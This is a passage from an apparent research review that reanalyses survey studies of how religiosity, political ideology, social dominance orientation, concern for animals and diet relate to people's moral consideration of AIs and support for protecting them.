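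Their survey contains a clue about how belief in a human soul relates to belief in spirits in technology. One of the four statements they wrote to measure techno-animism was "Human beings contain a spirit". They dropped it because it fitted poorly with the other three. The statistic they used, Cronbach's α, measures how consistently people answer a set of items, and it rose from .68 to .77 without that statement. If the items vary about equally, α depends only on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation, *r̄*:

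α = *k* *r̄* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*)

The average correlation *r̄* is about .35 across the six pairs among the four items and .53 across the three pairs among the three retained items, so the three pairs that involve the human spirit must average about .17. Belief in a human spirit is therefore only weakly related to seeing spirit in technology. People who believe in no spirits reject both ideas, which raises the correlation, while people who think that only humans have spirits lower it.

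Belief in human uniqueness is a weaker argument against moral consideration for AI than the soul argument, because someone can think that humans rank above all machines and still think it wrong to torment one. In the 2021 AIMS data of Pauketat and colleagues, 80% of those with an opinion agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans, and 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect. Even counting people with no opinion, at least three in ten respondents must have agreed with both statements.

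### Questions that assume sentience

Many survey questions include the premise that an AI can feel. How this premise affects the soul argument depends on how a person thinks feelings and souls are related.

If respondents think that feeling requires a soul, supposing that an AI feels means supposing that it has a soul, so the premise that AIs lack souls no longer applies. They may also refuse to suppose it and choose "No opinion", which the AIMS indices count as the midpoint. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that people who think sentient AI is impossible may have answered supportively anyway because the survey implied that it could exist. In all three cases, a religious objection to AI would be hard to see in the results.

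People who think a being could feel without a soul can accept the assumption that an AI is sentient and still deny it moral standing because it has no soul. The assumption only bypasses the argument about souls for people who connect sentience with having one.

Religion could also make people more willing to see minds in machines. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) suggests that religious life cultivates humility, anthropomorphic thinking and sensitivity to agency, which may make believers more open to moral advice from AI. Taking advice from an AI is different from thinking that it can be wronged, but a habit of seeing agency and human-like qualities in things could plausibly increase both. That would work against any effect of the soul argument.

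### Religious and non-religious participants

Pauketat and Anthis asked about robots and AIs in general, without assuming sentience, so the soul argument could have affected the answers. They coded religious participants as 0 and non-religious participants as 1, so the published coefficients (β = .02, −.09 and −.03) describe the non-religious group. The table reverses the signs to show how religious participants differed.

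| Outcome | Religious minus non-religious | 95% confidence interval | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind, future AIs (0–100) | −0.89 | −6.51 to 4.73 | −0.04 |
| Moral expansiveness (0–36) | +0.88 | −0.35 to 2.11 | +0.18 |
| Moral exclusion (1–7, high means less consideration) | +0.10 | −0.30 to 0.50 | +0.06 |

None of the differences between religious and non-religious participants is significant. The largest is in moral expansiveness. Religious participants had slightly wider moral circles, but most of that scale is about humans, animals and nature. On the two outcomes that concern only AIs, the groups were almost identical. The relation between *b* and β implies that between about 30% and 70% of participants were religious, so both groups were well represented.

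Like the age coefficients, the religiosity coefficients include any effect that works through beliefs about machines, but they compare people with the same political views. Religious Americans tend to be more conservative, so the coefficient for political views may include some of the difference between religious and non-religious people.

The confidence intervals make it unlikely that religious and non-religious people differ by more than about 0.3 standard deviations on either AI outcome, but a doctrine could still have a large effect on the people who accept it. If a quarter of religious participants accepted the soul argument and scored 0.8 standard deviations higher on moral exclusion than everyone else, the religious and non-religious averages would differ by only 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 standard deviations, which is within the interval.

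A better test would ask about the premises themselves. Let *S* be 1 for people who think that only beings with souls matter morally, and *M* be 1 for people who think that machines cannot have souls, with 0 for everyone else:

support = *a* + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*M* + *b*₃(*S* × *M*)

The product *S* × *M* is 1 only for people who hold both beliefs. If the soul argument explains their views, *b*₃ should be clearly negative, while *b*₁ and *b*₂ should be close to zero, because neither premise alone leads to the conclusion. A yes-or-no question about religion cannot replace this test.

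### Strength of religiosity

Dreksler and colleagues also found little connection between religiosity and moral consideration. They used a seven-point measure, which should be better at detecting an effect than the yes-or-no measure.

Members of the public were asked whether an AI with subjective experience should have each of nine protections, rights or responsibilities. The study reports no association between religiosity and their answers on any of the nine. About 325 people answered each item, so a standardized coefficient had to reach roughly .11 to be significant, and the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

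More religious AI researchers were slightly less likely to agree that such an AI should "be respected and treated the same as other people". This could reflect a belief in human uniqueness, since the statement involves equality with humans as well as respect. If the soul argument explained the result, more religious researchers should also have been less supportive of legal protection and personal care, but Dreksler and colleagues report no such associations. The result could also be a false positive. Nine items in two samples make 18 tests of religiosity, so we would expect about one significant result by chance.

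Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether society should protect the welfare of AIs with subjective experience for their own sake, the question closest to the definition of moral consideration. They again report no association with religiosity in either group. This is stronger evidence against a large effect, because 726 members of the public answered the question, enough for a coefficient of about .07 to be significant.

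Religiosity also did not predict when either group expected an AI with subjective experience to exist. This is weak evidence against the second premise's influence. Someone who thinks that experience requires a soul, and that machines cannot have one, would answer "never", but about half the respondents had to name years and could not choose that answer. All respondents separately gave the probability that AI would never have subjective experience, which averaged 37% among the public and 29% among the researchers. This probability would have tested the premise better than the outcome used in the regressions, which was the date by which respondents thought such an AI was 50% likely.

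Doubts about machine minds are common, but how common depends on the capacity. In another part of the survey, 24% of the public said AI would never have subjective experience, 47% said it would never have positive or negative experiences such as pleasure and pain, and 52% said it would never have emotions. A study of religious doubt about machines should therefore ask about feelings as well as experience in general.

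### Religion and caution about AI

Among the US public, more religious people were more supportive of banning AI with subjective experience and of regulating it now. More religious AI researchers agreed more strongly that governments should encourage its development and deployment. Religiosity therefore did not predict the same attitude toward building such systems in both groups. This may be because the researchers' religious traditions differ from those of the US public, or because religious people who choose a career in AI are unusually enthusiastic about it.

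As with gender, the results on regulation and bans are poor evidence about moral consideration. Religious people may also support a ban because they think only God should create what it would prohibit. The evidence of a link with religiosity is weak too. Dreksler and colleagues report three significant results from 28 tests, which cover fourteen statements on governance and risk in each of the two groups. We would expect one or two by chance.

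Religiosity was most clearly associated with whose views people thought should count when deciding whether an AI has subjective experience. In both samples, more religious respondents gave greater weight to policymakers and the public. They also gave more weight to philosophers of mind in the public sample and to moral philosophers in the researcher sample. Six of the 16 tests were therefore significant, when about one would be expected by chance. More religious people may be more willing to consult a wide range of sources, as Zheng suggests, or they may give higher ratings on this kind of question. The survey did not offer religious leaders as an option.

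The AIMS results are harder to interpret. For 2021, Pauketat and colleagues list religiosity among the traits that predicted only some outcomes, but they do not give the direction in their summary. In the supplement to the 2023 wave, being religious was among the most consistent predictors, but the outcomes included attitudes to risk, so the result may reflect fear of AI more than concern for AIs.

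Differences between outcomes therefore explain the mixed results better than differences in how religion was measured. Both the yes-or-no question and the seven-point scale show little association with moral consideration, but the seven-point scale is linked to support for regulation and bans among the public. Sample size may also matter, as it may for gender. Neither measure captures doctrine, so the soul argument could still influence a minority of believers.

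### Could AI affect religion?

If a survey found that religious people show less concern for AIs, religion might not be the cause. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) propose in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that the spread of robots and AI helps explain why religion has declined around the world. If contact with AI makes people both less religious and more concerned about AIs, religiosity and concern would be negatively associated even if nobody used the soul argument.

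Pauketat and Anthis adjusted for how often people encounter AI, and Dreksler and colleagues adjusted for use of generative AI, so both removed part of this possible effect. Neither adjustment covers someone's whole history with the technology. For example, a factory worker who was replaced by a robot twenty years ago may never use a chatbot, but losing the job could still have changed both their faith and their view of machines.

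## Political ideology

Researchers measure political ideology in several ways, each suited to a different explanation of why ideology might matter. Left-right self-placement asks people to place themselves on a scale, which in American surveys usually runs from "very liberal" (meaning left of centre) to "very conservative". Party identification is the party a person feels they belong to. Social dominance orientation, or SDO, is a preference for a society in which some groups stand above others. Pauketat and Anthis measured it by asking how much people agreed with four statements, such as "Having some groups on top really benefits everybody".

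The three tend to go together, but not always. Someone may vote Republican because their family always has, while holding liberal views on most issues. A conservative may value tradition and low taxes but dislike one group dominating another. A libertarian and a religious traditionalist may both choose "conservative" and disagree about much of what the state should do.

If liberals support AI protections because their moral circles are wider, self-placement on a liberal-conservative scale should predict support. If attachment to hierarchy explains the difference between liberals and conservatives, social dominance orientation (SDO) should predict support even among people with the same politics. If people adopt the positions of their party's leaders, party identification should be the best predictor, but only after those leaders have taken positions. Nearly all the evidence is about self-placement,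 and none of the regressions discussed here uses party identification.

### Reasons for liberals to support protections more, or less

Martínez and Winter cite earlier research in which liberals extended empathy and compassion more universally than conservatives did. If liberals' empathy and compassion also reach beyond humans and animals, they should show more consideration for AIs. Conservatives may also show less consideration because they tend to be higher in social dominance orientation (SDO), a preference for hierarchy among groups. People high in SDO tend to be more hostile to immigrants and more prone to speciesism, which means valuing animals less because of their species. Pauketat and Anthis expected them to show less consideration for AIs too.

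Distrust of AI companies could make liberals less supportive. A company may profit if its customers believe that its chatbot has feelings, so people who distrust the company may dismiss talk of AI welfare as marketing. But the same distrust could also lead people to support AI rights as a way to restrain these companies. Lucius Caviola's essay *AI rights will divide us* points out that companies stand to gain trillions of dollars from owning AI workers and would lose that value if the AIs owned themselves.

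Liberals may also fear that AI rights would displace human claims. Birhane and van Dijk argued in *Robot Rights?* (2020) that ethicists should attend to the people AI systems harm instead of debating rights for machines. Caviola's essay describes how AI rights and human claims could compete directly. Because AIs are easy to copy, they could soon outnumber human voters if each had a vote, and a fast-growing AI population could reduce income per head.

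This worry applies to votes and property much more than to protection from cruelty. If it influences liberals, they should be more supportive than conservatives of protecting AIs, but not of giving them power.

### Conservatism and moral exclusion

In Pauketat and Anthis's sample, more conservative participants were more willing to exclude AIs from moral consideration (β = .17). Each step to the right on the seven-point political scale was associated with 0.16 points more exclusion, so a "very conservative" person would score about one point, or 0.6 standard deviations, higher than a "very liberal" one. The confidence interval for that difference is 0.2 to 1.7 points. Correction for multiple tests raised the *p*-value from about .011 to .055, just above the threshold for significance.

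Political views had almost no association with the mind people attribute to future AIs (β = −.01) or with moral expansiveness (β = −.02). The second result fits poorly with the argument from wider moral circles, but the estimate is so imprecise that the most liberal people could still have wider circles than the most conservative by about half a standard deviation.

The three coefficients, one near the threshold and two near zero, might just reflect noise around a single weak association. The known correlation between moral exclusion and future mind (−.58) allows a rough check for those two outcomes. With exclusion reversed so that high scores mean more consideration, their political coefficients differ by about .15, or roughly two and a half standard errors, which would be unusual if politics were equally related to both. This suggests that conservatives in this sample saw about as much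 potential for machines to have minds as liberals did, but were less willing to apply standards of fairness to them.

### Social dominance orientation

SDO predicted none of the three outcomes reliably. Its coefficients were −.10 for future mind, −.02 for moral expansiveness and .02 for moral exclusion.

Pauketat and Anthis added social dominance orientation (SDO) to their model two steps after political views, so the SDO coefficients compare people with the same politics. Any influence that SDO shares with conservatism is already part of the coefficient for conservatism. SDO added little beyond political views, but this doesn't show that attitudes toward hierarchy are irrelevant.

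The sample was also poorly suited to studying people who favour hierarchy. SDO averaged 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.27. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one participant in twelve would be above the midpoint. With so few high scorers, the slope is uncertain. Based on the interval for moral exclusion, someone at the top of the SDO scale could score anywhere from 1 point lower to 1.3 points higher than someone at the bottom. If only a strong preference for hierarchy affects views of AI, a sample like this would probably miss the effect.

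The researchers also tested whether SDO correlated with substratism, the tendency to value artificial beings less because they are not made of biological material. The correlation was .16, so the two shared less than 3% of their variation. Earlier work had found a moderate correlation between SDO and speciesism. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that prejudice against machines may be psychologically separate from a preference for hierarchy among groups. This is plausible, but a narrow range of SDO scores would also weaken the correlation. Separating the two explanations would require a sample with more people who favour hierarchy.

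### Legal protection, personhood and lawsuits

Martínez and Winter found that liberals wanted more legal protection for sentient AI than conservatives did. The size of the difference has to be reconstructed, because the coefficient they report for politics, 47.92, is almost certainly the intercept, which is the score the model predicts for a centrist. A slope that steep would exceed their 100-point scale after about two of the seven political categories.

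The *p*-value they give, 0.0000149, does fit a political slope. It corresponds to a *t*-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) of about 4.35. With one predictor and 1,061 people, that implies a correlation of

*r* = *t* ÷ √(*t*² + *n* − 2) = 4.35 ÷ √(4.35² + 1,059) ≈ .13

A difference of one standard deviation in political views is associated with a difference of about 4 points on the 100-point scale. This is small compared with the differences between kinds of beneficiary. Respondents gave sentient AI an average of 50, compared with 73 for animals and 85 for the environment.

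Liberals were also more likely to accept that at least some sentient AIs are "persons". The log-odds of accepting this rise by .098 with each of the six steps from "strongly conservative" to "strongly liberal", so the odds are about 1.8 times as high for strong liberals as for strong conservatives. If a third of centrists accept personhood, the model implies that about 27% of strong conservatives and 40% of strong liberals do.

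Politics did not significantly predict whether people would let sentient AI bring lawsuits (*p* = .226). Martínez and Winter suggest that compassion influences judgements about lawsuits less than judgements about protection, which would fit the idea that liberals are readier to protect AIs than to empower them. However, finding a significant result only for personhood does not establish that politics matters more for personhood than for lawsuits. If the standard errors are similar, the coefficient for lawsuits is about .04 or −.04, and .04 would not be clearly different from the .098 for personhood.

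### Protection and power among the public and AI researchers

Dreksler and colleagues measured political ideology on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Among the US public, people further to the right were less likely to think that an AI with subjective experience should have computing rights, legal protection from harm, or the kind of care that people give their pets. AI researchers further to the right were also slightly less supportive of legal protection and care. At least five results were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one, and the results for legal protection and care appeared in both groups.

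In both groups, people on the right were also less supportive of protecting the welfare of such AIs for their own sake. Finding the same pattern among AI researchers is useful because they know the technology well and work in many countries, where "left" and "right" can mean different things.

Dreksler and colleagues highlight no political difference over giving AIs civil rights or the autonomy to act freely. A modest difference could have gone undetected or unmentioned, but the pattern resembles the one for lawsuits. Politics is related to support for protecting AIs from harm, but there is little sign that it is related to support for giving them power. We would expect this if liberals sympathise with AIs but worry about human interests, though neither survey asked people for their reasons.

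Political orientation did not significantly predict when the public expected AI with subjective experience to exist. In this survey too, left and right seem to disagree more about how to treat such an AI than about whether one will exist.

### The 2024 AIMS samples

The AIMS survey of late 2024 gives the most precise estimates. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative), the Ipsos respondents averaged 3.14 and the Prolific respondents 2.83. Pauketat and colleagues calculated how much this political difference contributed to the gap between the two samples on each index.

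As with gender, dividing the contribution of politics to each gap by the difference in averages (0.31) gives an approximate coefficient. The table shows the published shares, the difference each coefficient implies between the two ends of the political scale, and an approximate β based on standard deviations calculated from the published standard errors.

| Index, AIMS 2024 | Share of gap due to politics | Very conservative minus very liberal | Approximate β for conservatism |
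|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (0–100) | 5% | +3.2 | .04 |
| Moral concern for eleven kinds of AI | 1.7% | +0.1 | .03 |
| Concern for the treatment of sentient AIs (1–7) | −26.8% | −0.7 | −.12 |
| Caution about developing sentient AI (1–7) | 2.3% | +0.1 | .01 |
| Support for protecting sentient AIs, the "activism" index (1–7) | −20.3% | −0.6 | −.11 |
| Perceived threat (1–7) | 4.6% | +0.1 | .02 |

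Conservatives showed less concern than liberals for how people treat sentient AIs and less support for protecting them. They attributed as much mind to AIs as liberals did, or very slightly more, and had about the same moral concern for the eleven kinds of AI. With about 2,600 respondents, a β of roughly .04 is statistically significant. The associations with concern about treatment and support for protection are much larger than that, and the others are at or below it.

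The β of −.12 for treatment is close in size to the correlation of .13 in Martínez and Winter's survey, which has the opposite sign because high scores there meant liberal. It is also compatible with Pauketat and Anthis's .17 for moral exclusion. All three results indicate somewhat less consideration among conservatives.

The Prolific respondents were more liberal than the other sample, which should have put them about 0.05 points higher on concern for treatment, but they scored 0.19 points lower. Something else about the people on Prolific, which the demographic variables do not capture, more than cancelled out the effect of their politics. Comparing only the two samples' averages would therefore wrongly suggest that liberals are less concerned.

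It is unclear why politics predicts concern for treatment but not moral concern. The treatment questions specify that the AIs are sentient, while the list of eleven includes factory robots, for which liberals may see as little reason for concern as conservatives do. Liberals could be more willing to accept that a being that can suffer deserves protection, but no more inclined to think that any particular machine can suffer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pauketat and Anthis found their association with moral exclusion without telling participants to assume sentience.

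Attitudes to government may also play a part, since conservatives may oppose the laws and standards in the activism index more than their purpose. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, right-wing members of the public were less supportive of immediately regulating AI with subjective experience and more supportive of never regulating it. But a general dislike of government action should also make conservatives less willing to ban the development of sentient AI, and the AIMS index of caution, which is about bans, shows no such difference. This dislike also would not explain why right-wing respondents were less likely to say that an AI deserves the care people give to pets.

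### What a forced choice can reveal

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 US participants on Prolific pairs of imaginary AIs and asked which would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant made 13 choices between AIs whose features, such as intelligence, appearance and cooperation, varied at random. Participants were 22 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that expressed emotions "to a great extent" than one that expressed none.

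The researchers also tested whether the effects of the features depended on political views. They reported the results in a supplement and drew no political conclusion in the main paper. The design can show whether liberals and conservatives care about different features, but not which group cares more about AIs, because everyone had to choose one AI from each pair. A person who thinks harming machines is never wrong therefore contributes as many choices as a person who thinks it is always wrong.

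Ladak and colleagues separately asked participants, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether it could ever be wrong to harm an artificial being. Regressing those answers on political views would be a better test, and the data are public.

### Will AI rights divide people by party?

*AI rights will divide us* predicts that people will disagree widely about whether AIs are sentient and what they deserve, possibly to the point of national or even international conflict. It predicts that in-group favouritism, the cost of protections and fears for human safety will turn people against AI rights, while ethical concern and emotional bonds with AI companions will win people over. Hohmann reports in *Sentient AI* that the philosopher Jonathan Birch has a similar fear that people could split into two camps.

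*AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* (2026), a later chapter by Caviola, gives further reasons the disagreement may last: consciousness is hard to define and measure, people have conflicting economic, political and emotional incentives, and AIs can seem human while working very differently inside. The chapter lists political polarization among the risks.

The surveys show wide disagreement, but much less polarization by party. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 43% of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of AIs with subjective experience for their own sake, and 32% disagreed. Politics accounts for little of this kind of variation. With a correlation of .13, the more liberal of two randomly chosen people would favour more protection about 54 times in 100, only slightly more than the 50 expected by chance.

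The forces Caviola describes do not all act on the same political side. Cost might turn conservatives against AI rights, since right-wing respondents in both of Dreksler and colleagues' groups were more supportive of protecting the welfare of businesses. Safety fears could turn liberals against AI rights, since liberals are more supportive of regulating the technology. People of any political leaning could form emotional bonds with a chatbot.

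Party leaders could change this by taking opposite sides, and differences in trust might then make the disagreement harder to resolve. Right-wing members of the public gave less weight than others to neuroscientists, psychologists, moral philosophers and philosophers of mind in deciding whether an AI has subjective experience. If those experts concluded that some AI was conscious, liberals might accept the conclusion more readily than conservatives, and a disagreement that is now mostly about how to treat AI could extend to whether it is conscious. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) argues that ongoing public deliberation could help people find some common ground even if they never agree about consciousness.

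## Concern for animals and diet

People's views on animals might predict their views on AI better than their politics do, because views on animals and AI both concern whether a being has to be human to matter. Some surveys ask about attitudes to animals, for example whether respondents consider animal welfare an important social issue. Others measure speciesism, a prejudice against animals. Many ask only about diet.

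Diet is a poor guide to what people think of animals. Someone may avoid meat for health or religious reasons without caring much about animals, and most people who care about animals eat meat. Mendelová (2023), in *Humans, artificial intelligence and sentience*, reanalysed the 2021 AIMS data and found that most respondents would include animals in the moral circle. In Pauketat and colleagues' 2024 Ipsos sample, 90% described themselves as meat-eaters. If diets were similar in 2021, at least four in five of those who included animals ate meat.

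Speciesism also differs from a lack of concern for animals, since a person can want strict animal welfare laws and still think any human outranks any animal. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, developed a scale for speciesism and found that people's scores were stable over four weeks, correlated with other prejudices and predicted real decisions. According to Pauketat (2021), in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, people higher in speciesism were more likely to prefer a meat snack and to give money and time to human rather than nonhuman causes. Pauketat thinks a similar prejudice probably leads people to exclude AIs, but this is an analogy and doesn't show that people who are prejudiced against animals are also prejudiced against machines.

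### The spillover argument

Manoli and Pauketat, in a review for the Sentience Institute, define moral spillover as the transfer of moral attitudes or behaviours from one setting to another, such as from one kind of being to another. The main reason to expect spillover from animals to AIs is an argument about suffering:

1. Some people value animals because animals can suffer.
2. A sentient AI could suffer too.
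3. So these people should value sentient AIs.

The argument works only if "because" in the first premise means that the capacity to suffer is enough by itself. Someone who thinks animals matter because they are alive and can suffer has no reason to extend this concern to a machine. The "should" in the conclusion is also about consistency, so the argument predicts survey answers only if people apply their reasons consistently, which they often don't.

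Some evidence suggests that sentience matters to respondents. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a paper on the first AIMS surveys, reports significantly more moral concern when questions specified "sentient" AIs than when they covered all AIs. But three kinds of people could care a lot about animals and still not give the answers the argument predicts.

A person who values animals as part of nature may want wolves and coral reefs to survive, but not because an individual wolf can suffer. The first premise is false of this person, whose values don't extend to a data centre. Such people may be common. In the survey by Martínez and Winter, respondents wanted more legal protection for the environment than for animals, although a river cannot suffer. Martínez and Winter also describe an earlier survey in which law professors favoured protecting animals and the environment over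 sentient AI.

Someone who thinks that only living bodies can feel may accept both premises, since the second is only about sentient AIs, and still believe there will never be any. Their answers should depend on the question. They may support protection in principle or choose "No opinion" when asked how people ought to treat sentient AIs, but they would show little concern when asked about robots and AIs in general. Spillover should therefore be easier to find in AIMS, where most questions specify that the AIs are sentient, than in the study by Pauketat and Anthis, where the questions do not.

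A third person accepts the whole argument but fears that AI rights would draw effort away from animals. They might say that billions of animals are suffering now and that the movement to help them is short of money. This person could agree that sentient AIs deserve respect, yet oppose spending on research to protect them and deny that AI welfare is among the most important social issues. Causes may not always compete in this way. Manoli and Pauketat cite research on the nineteenth-century antislavery movement, some of whose activists later became early campaigners for animals. But those activists chose to take up a second cause, and others may not have.

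### Animals, the environment and sentient AIs in AIMS

Respondents to the 2021 AIMS survey responded to two statements, worded almost identically for animals, the environment and sentient AIs: that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, and that their welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world today.

Respondents ranked AIs well below animals and the environment. Whether a statement concerned animals, the environment or AIs accounted for 24% of the variation in answers about the moral circle and 34% in answers about social importance. On average, 17% of respondents chose "No opinion" on the statements about the treatment of sentient AIs, compared with 4% on the animal statements and 5% on the environmental ones.

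Concern for animals can spill over to AIs even if people rate AIs far below animals on average. Suppose one person rates animals 7 and AIs 4, and another rates animals 5 and AIs 2. Both rate AIs three points lower, but the person who cares more about animals also cares more about AIs. Correlations measure whether the two kinds of concern rise together, and Pauketat and colleagues found that people who showed more moral consideration for animals and the environment tended to show more for sentient AIs.

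Their summary gives the direction of these correlations but not their size, which could be very small. With the equivalent of 942 respondents, a correlation of about .07 would be statistically significant, even though the two attitudes would share only half a percent of their variation. Scoring "No opinion" as the midpoint probably weakens the correlations, because it gives a neutral score on AIs to many people who have definite views about animals.

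The environment result matters for the spillover argument. If concern about suffering were the only link between these attitudes, people who care about the environment should care more about AIs only because they also tend to care about animals. A better test would compare people who care equally about the environment to see whether those who care more about animals also care more about sentient AIs. If they don't, suffering is probably not the link.

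### A general moral circle or a habit of agreeing?

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the positive correlations may reflect a general widening of the moral circle. They also acknowledge that the correlations could reflect acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with survey statements whatever they are about. Agreement indicates more moral consideration on all four statements about animals and the environment and on all six in the index of concern for the treatment of sentient AIs, so a person who agrees with everything would score high on both.

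Rewording half of the statements would separate the two explanations. Suppose that each answer is the sum of a person's opinion and their tendency to agree, and that this tendency is unrelated to their opinions and equally strong for every statement. Let *C* be the part of the correlation that comes from opinions and *T* the part that comes from the tendency to agree:

both statements worded in favour: *r* = *C* + *T*

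one worded in favour, one against (with its score reversed): *r* = *C* − *T*

As a hypothetical example, if the correlation were .40 in the first case and .20 in the second, *C* would be .30 and *T* would be .10. AIMS included a few reversed questions, but *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* explains that the researchers did not vary the wording systematically because they were concerned about the survey's length.

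Other AIMS results suggest that the habit of agreeing is not very strong. The caution index consists of three statements in favour of bans, so habitual agreement should make it correlate with concern for sentient AIs, but it doesn't. (Habitual agreement could still be hidden if people who care about AIs are more opposed to bans, because the two effects could cancel out.) The animal index also correlates positively with moral concern for eleven kinds of AI. For this measure, respondents rated how much concern they should show for each kind, rather than agreeing or disagreeing with statements. Some people may still choose high numbers on any scale, or give the answers they think sound kind.

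Pauketat and Anthis had participants place entities in circles of concern, which provides a check that doesn't depend on agreement. In the factor analysis of these and other answers, each item's loading on a factor indicates how strongly the two are related when the other factors are held constant. The table shows the loadings of six entities on three of the six factors.

| Entity | "Comfortable" expansion | "Novel" expansion | Practical consideration of AIs |
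|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee | .68 | .00 | .02 |
| Chimpanzee | .57 | .26 | .09 |
| Chicken | .49 | .28 | .02 |
| Apple tree | .28 | .46 | −.06 |
| Robot | .13 | .35 | .37 |
| AI | .16 | .37 | .39 |

People who placed chickens and chimpanzees high tended to place refugees and neighbours high too. Where they placed AIs was more closely related to where they placed apple trees, and to their views on fairness and rights for AIs. This fits poorly with the idea that people sort beings by their capacity to suffer, which would group chickens with AIs and leave out the tree, and with the idea of a single moral circle that grows outwards from humans. But the study didn't describe the AIs as sentient, so participants may have grouped them with apple trees because they thought neither can feel. Chickens and chimpanzees also have modest loadings on the same factor as AIs, so concern for animals and concern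 for AIs may still be weakly connected.

### How many vegans were there?

Among the many predictors of moral consideration of AIs in the 2021 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues single out a vegan diet and exposure to AI narratives. They interpret the vegan result as support for spillover, because veganism usually involves a sense of obligation to animals but not necessarily to every sentient being.

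The problem is that vegans are rare. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, five or six of the 1,099 respondents (0.5%) were vegan. If the share was the same in 2021, about six of the 1,232 respondents were vegan.

The average for six vegans is very uncertain. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of six, or about 0.41 standard deviations, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.8 standard deviations either way. If one of the six had answered 1 instead of 7 throughout an index, the average would have fallen by one point. Finding the same result on several indices adds little evidence, because the same six people answered all of them.

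With a group this small, a significant result is also likely to be an overestimate. If vegans really score 0.3 standard deviations above meat-eaters, a sample with six vegans would find a significant difference only about one time in nine. To be significant, the difference in the sample would have to be at least 0.8 standard deviations, more than two and a half times the true one.

The researchers report unstandardized coefficients, which also makes veganism look important. The coefficient for vegans is the whole difference between vegans and meat-eaters, while the coefficient for exposure to AI narratives is the difference for one step on a frequency scale.

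The 2024 data could provide a better test. The Prolific sample had about 15 vegans among its 1,510 respondents, so the two samples together had about 20, which would narrow the margin of error to roughly 0.44 standard deviations. Vegetarians would be more useful because the samples included about 100 of them (2.5% of the Ipsos sample and 5% of the Prolific one), for a margin of about 0.2. If concern for animals explains the result for vegans, vegetarians should score between vegans and meat-eaters. The published analysis of the 2024 samples reports the effects of age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI, but not diet, so it doesn't show whether the 2021 finding recurred.

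Differences in diet probably do little to make messages about AI seem more persuasive on Prolific than they would be in the general population, although Pauketat and colleagues give them as one reason this might happen. Vegans and vegetarians made up 6% of the Prolific sample and 3% of the Ipsos sample. Even if they scored a full standard deviation higher than everyone else, the extra 3 percentage points would raise the Prolific average by only 0.03 standard deviations.

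### Diet and donations in the 2021 Prolific study

Pauketat and Anthis compared meat-eaters with everyone who had a restricted diet. The relation between *b* and β implies that about one participant in six (roughly 45 people) had a restricted diet.

| Outcome | Restricted diet minus meat-eaters | 95% confidence interval | β | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind, future AIs (0–100) | +4.91 | −2.18 to 12.01 | .08 | +0.22 |
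| Moral expansiveness (0–36) | +0.93 | −0.62 to 2.48 | .07 | +0.19 |
| Moral exclusion (1–7, high means less consideration) | −0.18 | −0.69 to 0.32 | −.04 | −0.11 |

People with restricted diets show more consideration on all three measures, but none of the differences is significant. The smallest difference is for moral exclusion, the most direct of the three measures. The small difference in moral expansiveness is surprising, since two of the twelve entities in that measure are a chimpanzee and a chicken.

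These weak results don't contradict the AIMS finding, because the groups are different. In the 2024 Prolific sample, about one in fourteen people with a restricted diet was vegan. At that rate, the group of 45 would have included about three vegans. If those three scored 0.8 standard deviations above meat-eaters and the other 42 scored no higher than meat-eaters, the average difference would be less than 0.06 standard deviations, far too small to detect.

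Pauketat cites a study that linked eating meat to denying that animals have the mental states needed to suffer. People may deny these mental states partly to feel better about eating meat. If so, diet would predict beliefs about animal minds much better than beliefs about AI minds, because meat-eaters would have no similar motive to deny that a machine could feel.

Diet predicted one outcome in the study, how much of their bonus people donated, better than any other trait did. This is weak evidence about concern for AI, because the two most popular recipients were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. The researchers call it unsurprising that people who avoid animal products give more when offered an animal charity.

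The correlations between donations and attitudes to AI are more informative. If most of the money went to animals, donations are a rough measure of concern for animals that a habit of agreeing with survey statements can't inflate. People who donated more supported AI rights slightly more and scored slightly lower on moral exclusion. They also placed a higher value on future AIs' feelings (*r* = .12). Pauketat and Anthis suggest that moral consideration may generalise from animals to AIs, or the reverse.

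This is some of the best evidence for a connection, but the connection is weak, with only 1% to 2% of the variation shared. General generosity could explain it, as could the people who chose one of the three less popular organisations, whose work is closer to AI. Comparing donors to each charity would help, because a donation to Mercy For Animals suggests concern about suffering, while one to the World Wildlife Fund could just as well come from someone who values animals as part of nature. If the spillover argument is right, only donations to Mercy For Animals should be associated with concern for sentient AIs.

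### Experiments on spillover

A correlation between concern for animals and concern for AIs doesn't show that one leads to the other. A 2016 study that Manoli and Pauketat describe comes closest to showing this. In it, five- and seven-year-olds with a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. The researchers did not assign the dogs, though, so families that keep dogs may differ in other ways. The children may also have been responding to the robot's shape. The argument from suffering applies equally to a sentient program with no body, but Manoli and Pauketat caution that concern for a dog may not carry over to a language model.

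*Extending perspective taking to nonhuman animals and artificial entities* reports two experiments on whether imagining the perspective of an animal (in the first) or an artificial entity (in the second) increases moral concern. The comparison groups received neutral instructions or tried to stay objective. Imagining the other's perspective had no overall effect on moral attitudes. It had a positive indirect effect by increasing empathy and the sense of overlap between oneself and the other, but trying to stay objective also had a positive effect of its own, which partly cancelled this out in the comparison. The indirect effects extended to animals in general in the first study and to artificial entities in general in the second, but neither result shows concern transferring from animals to AIs.

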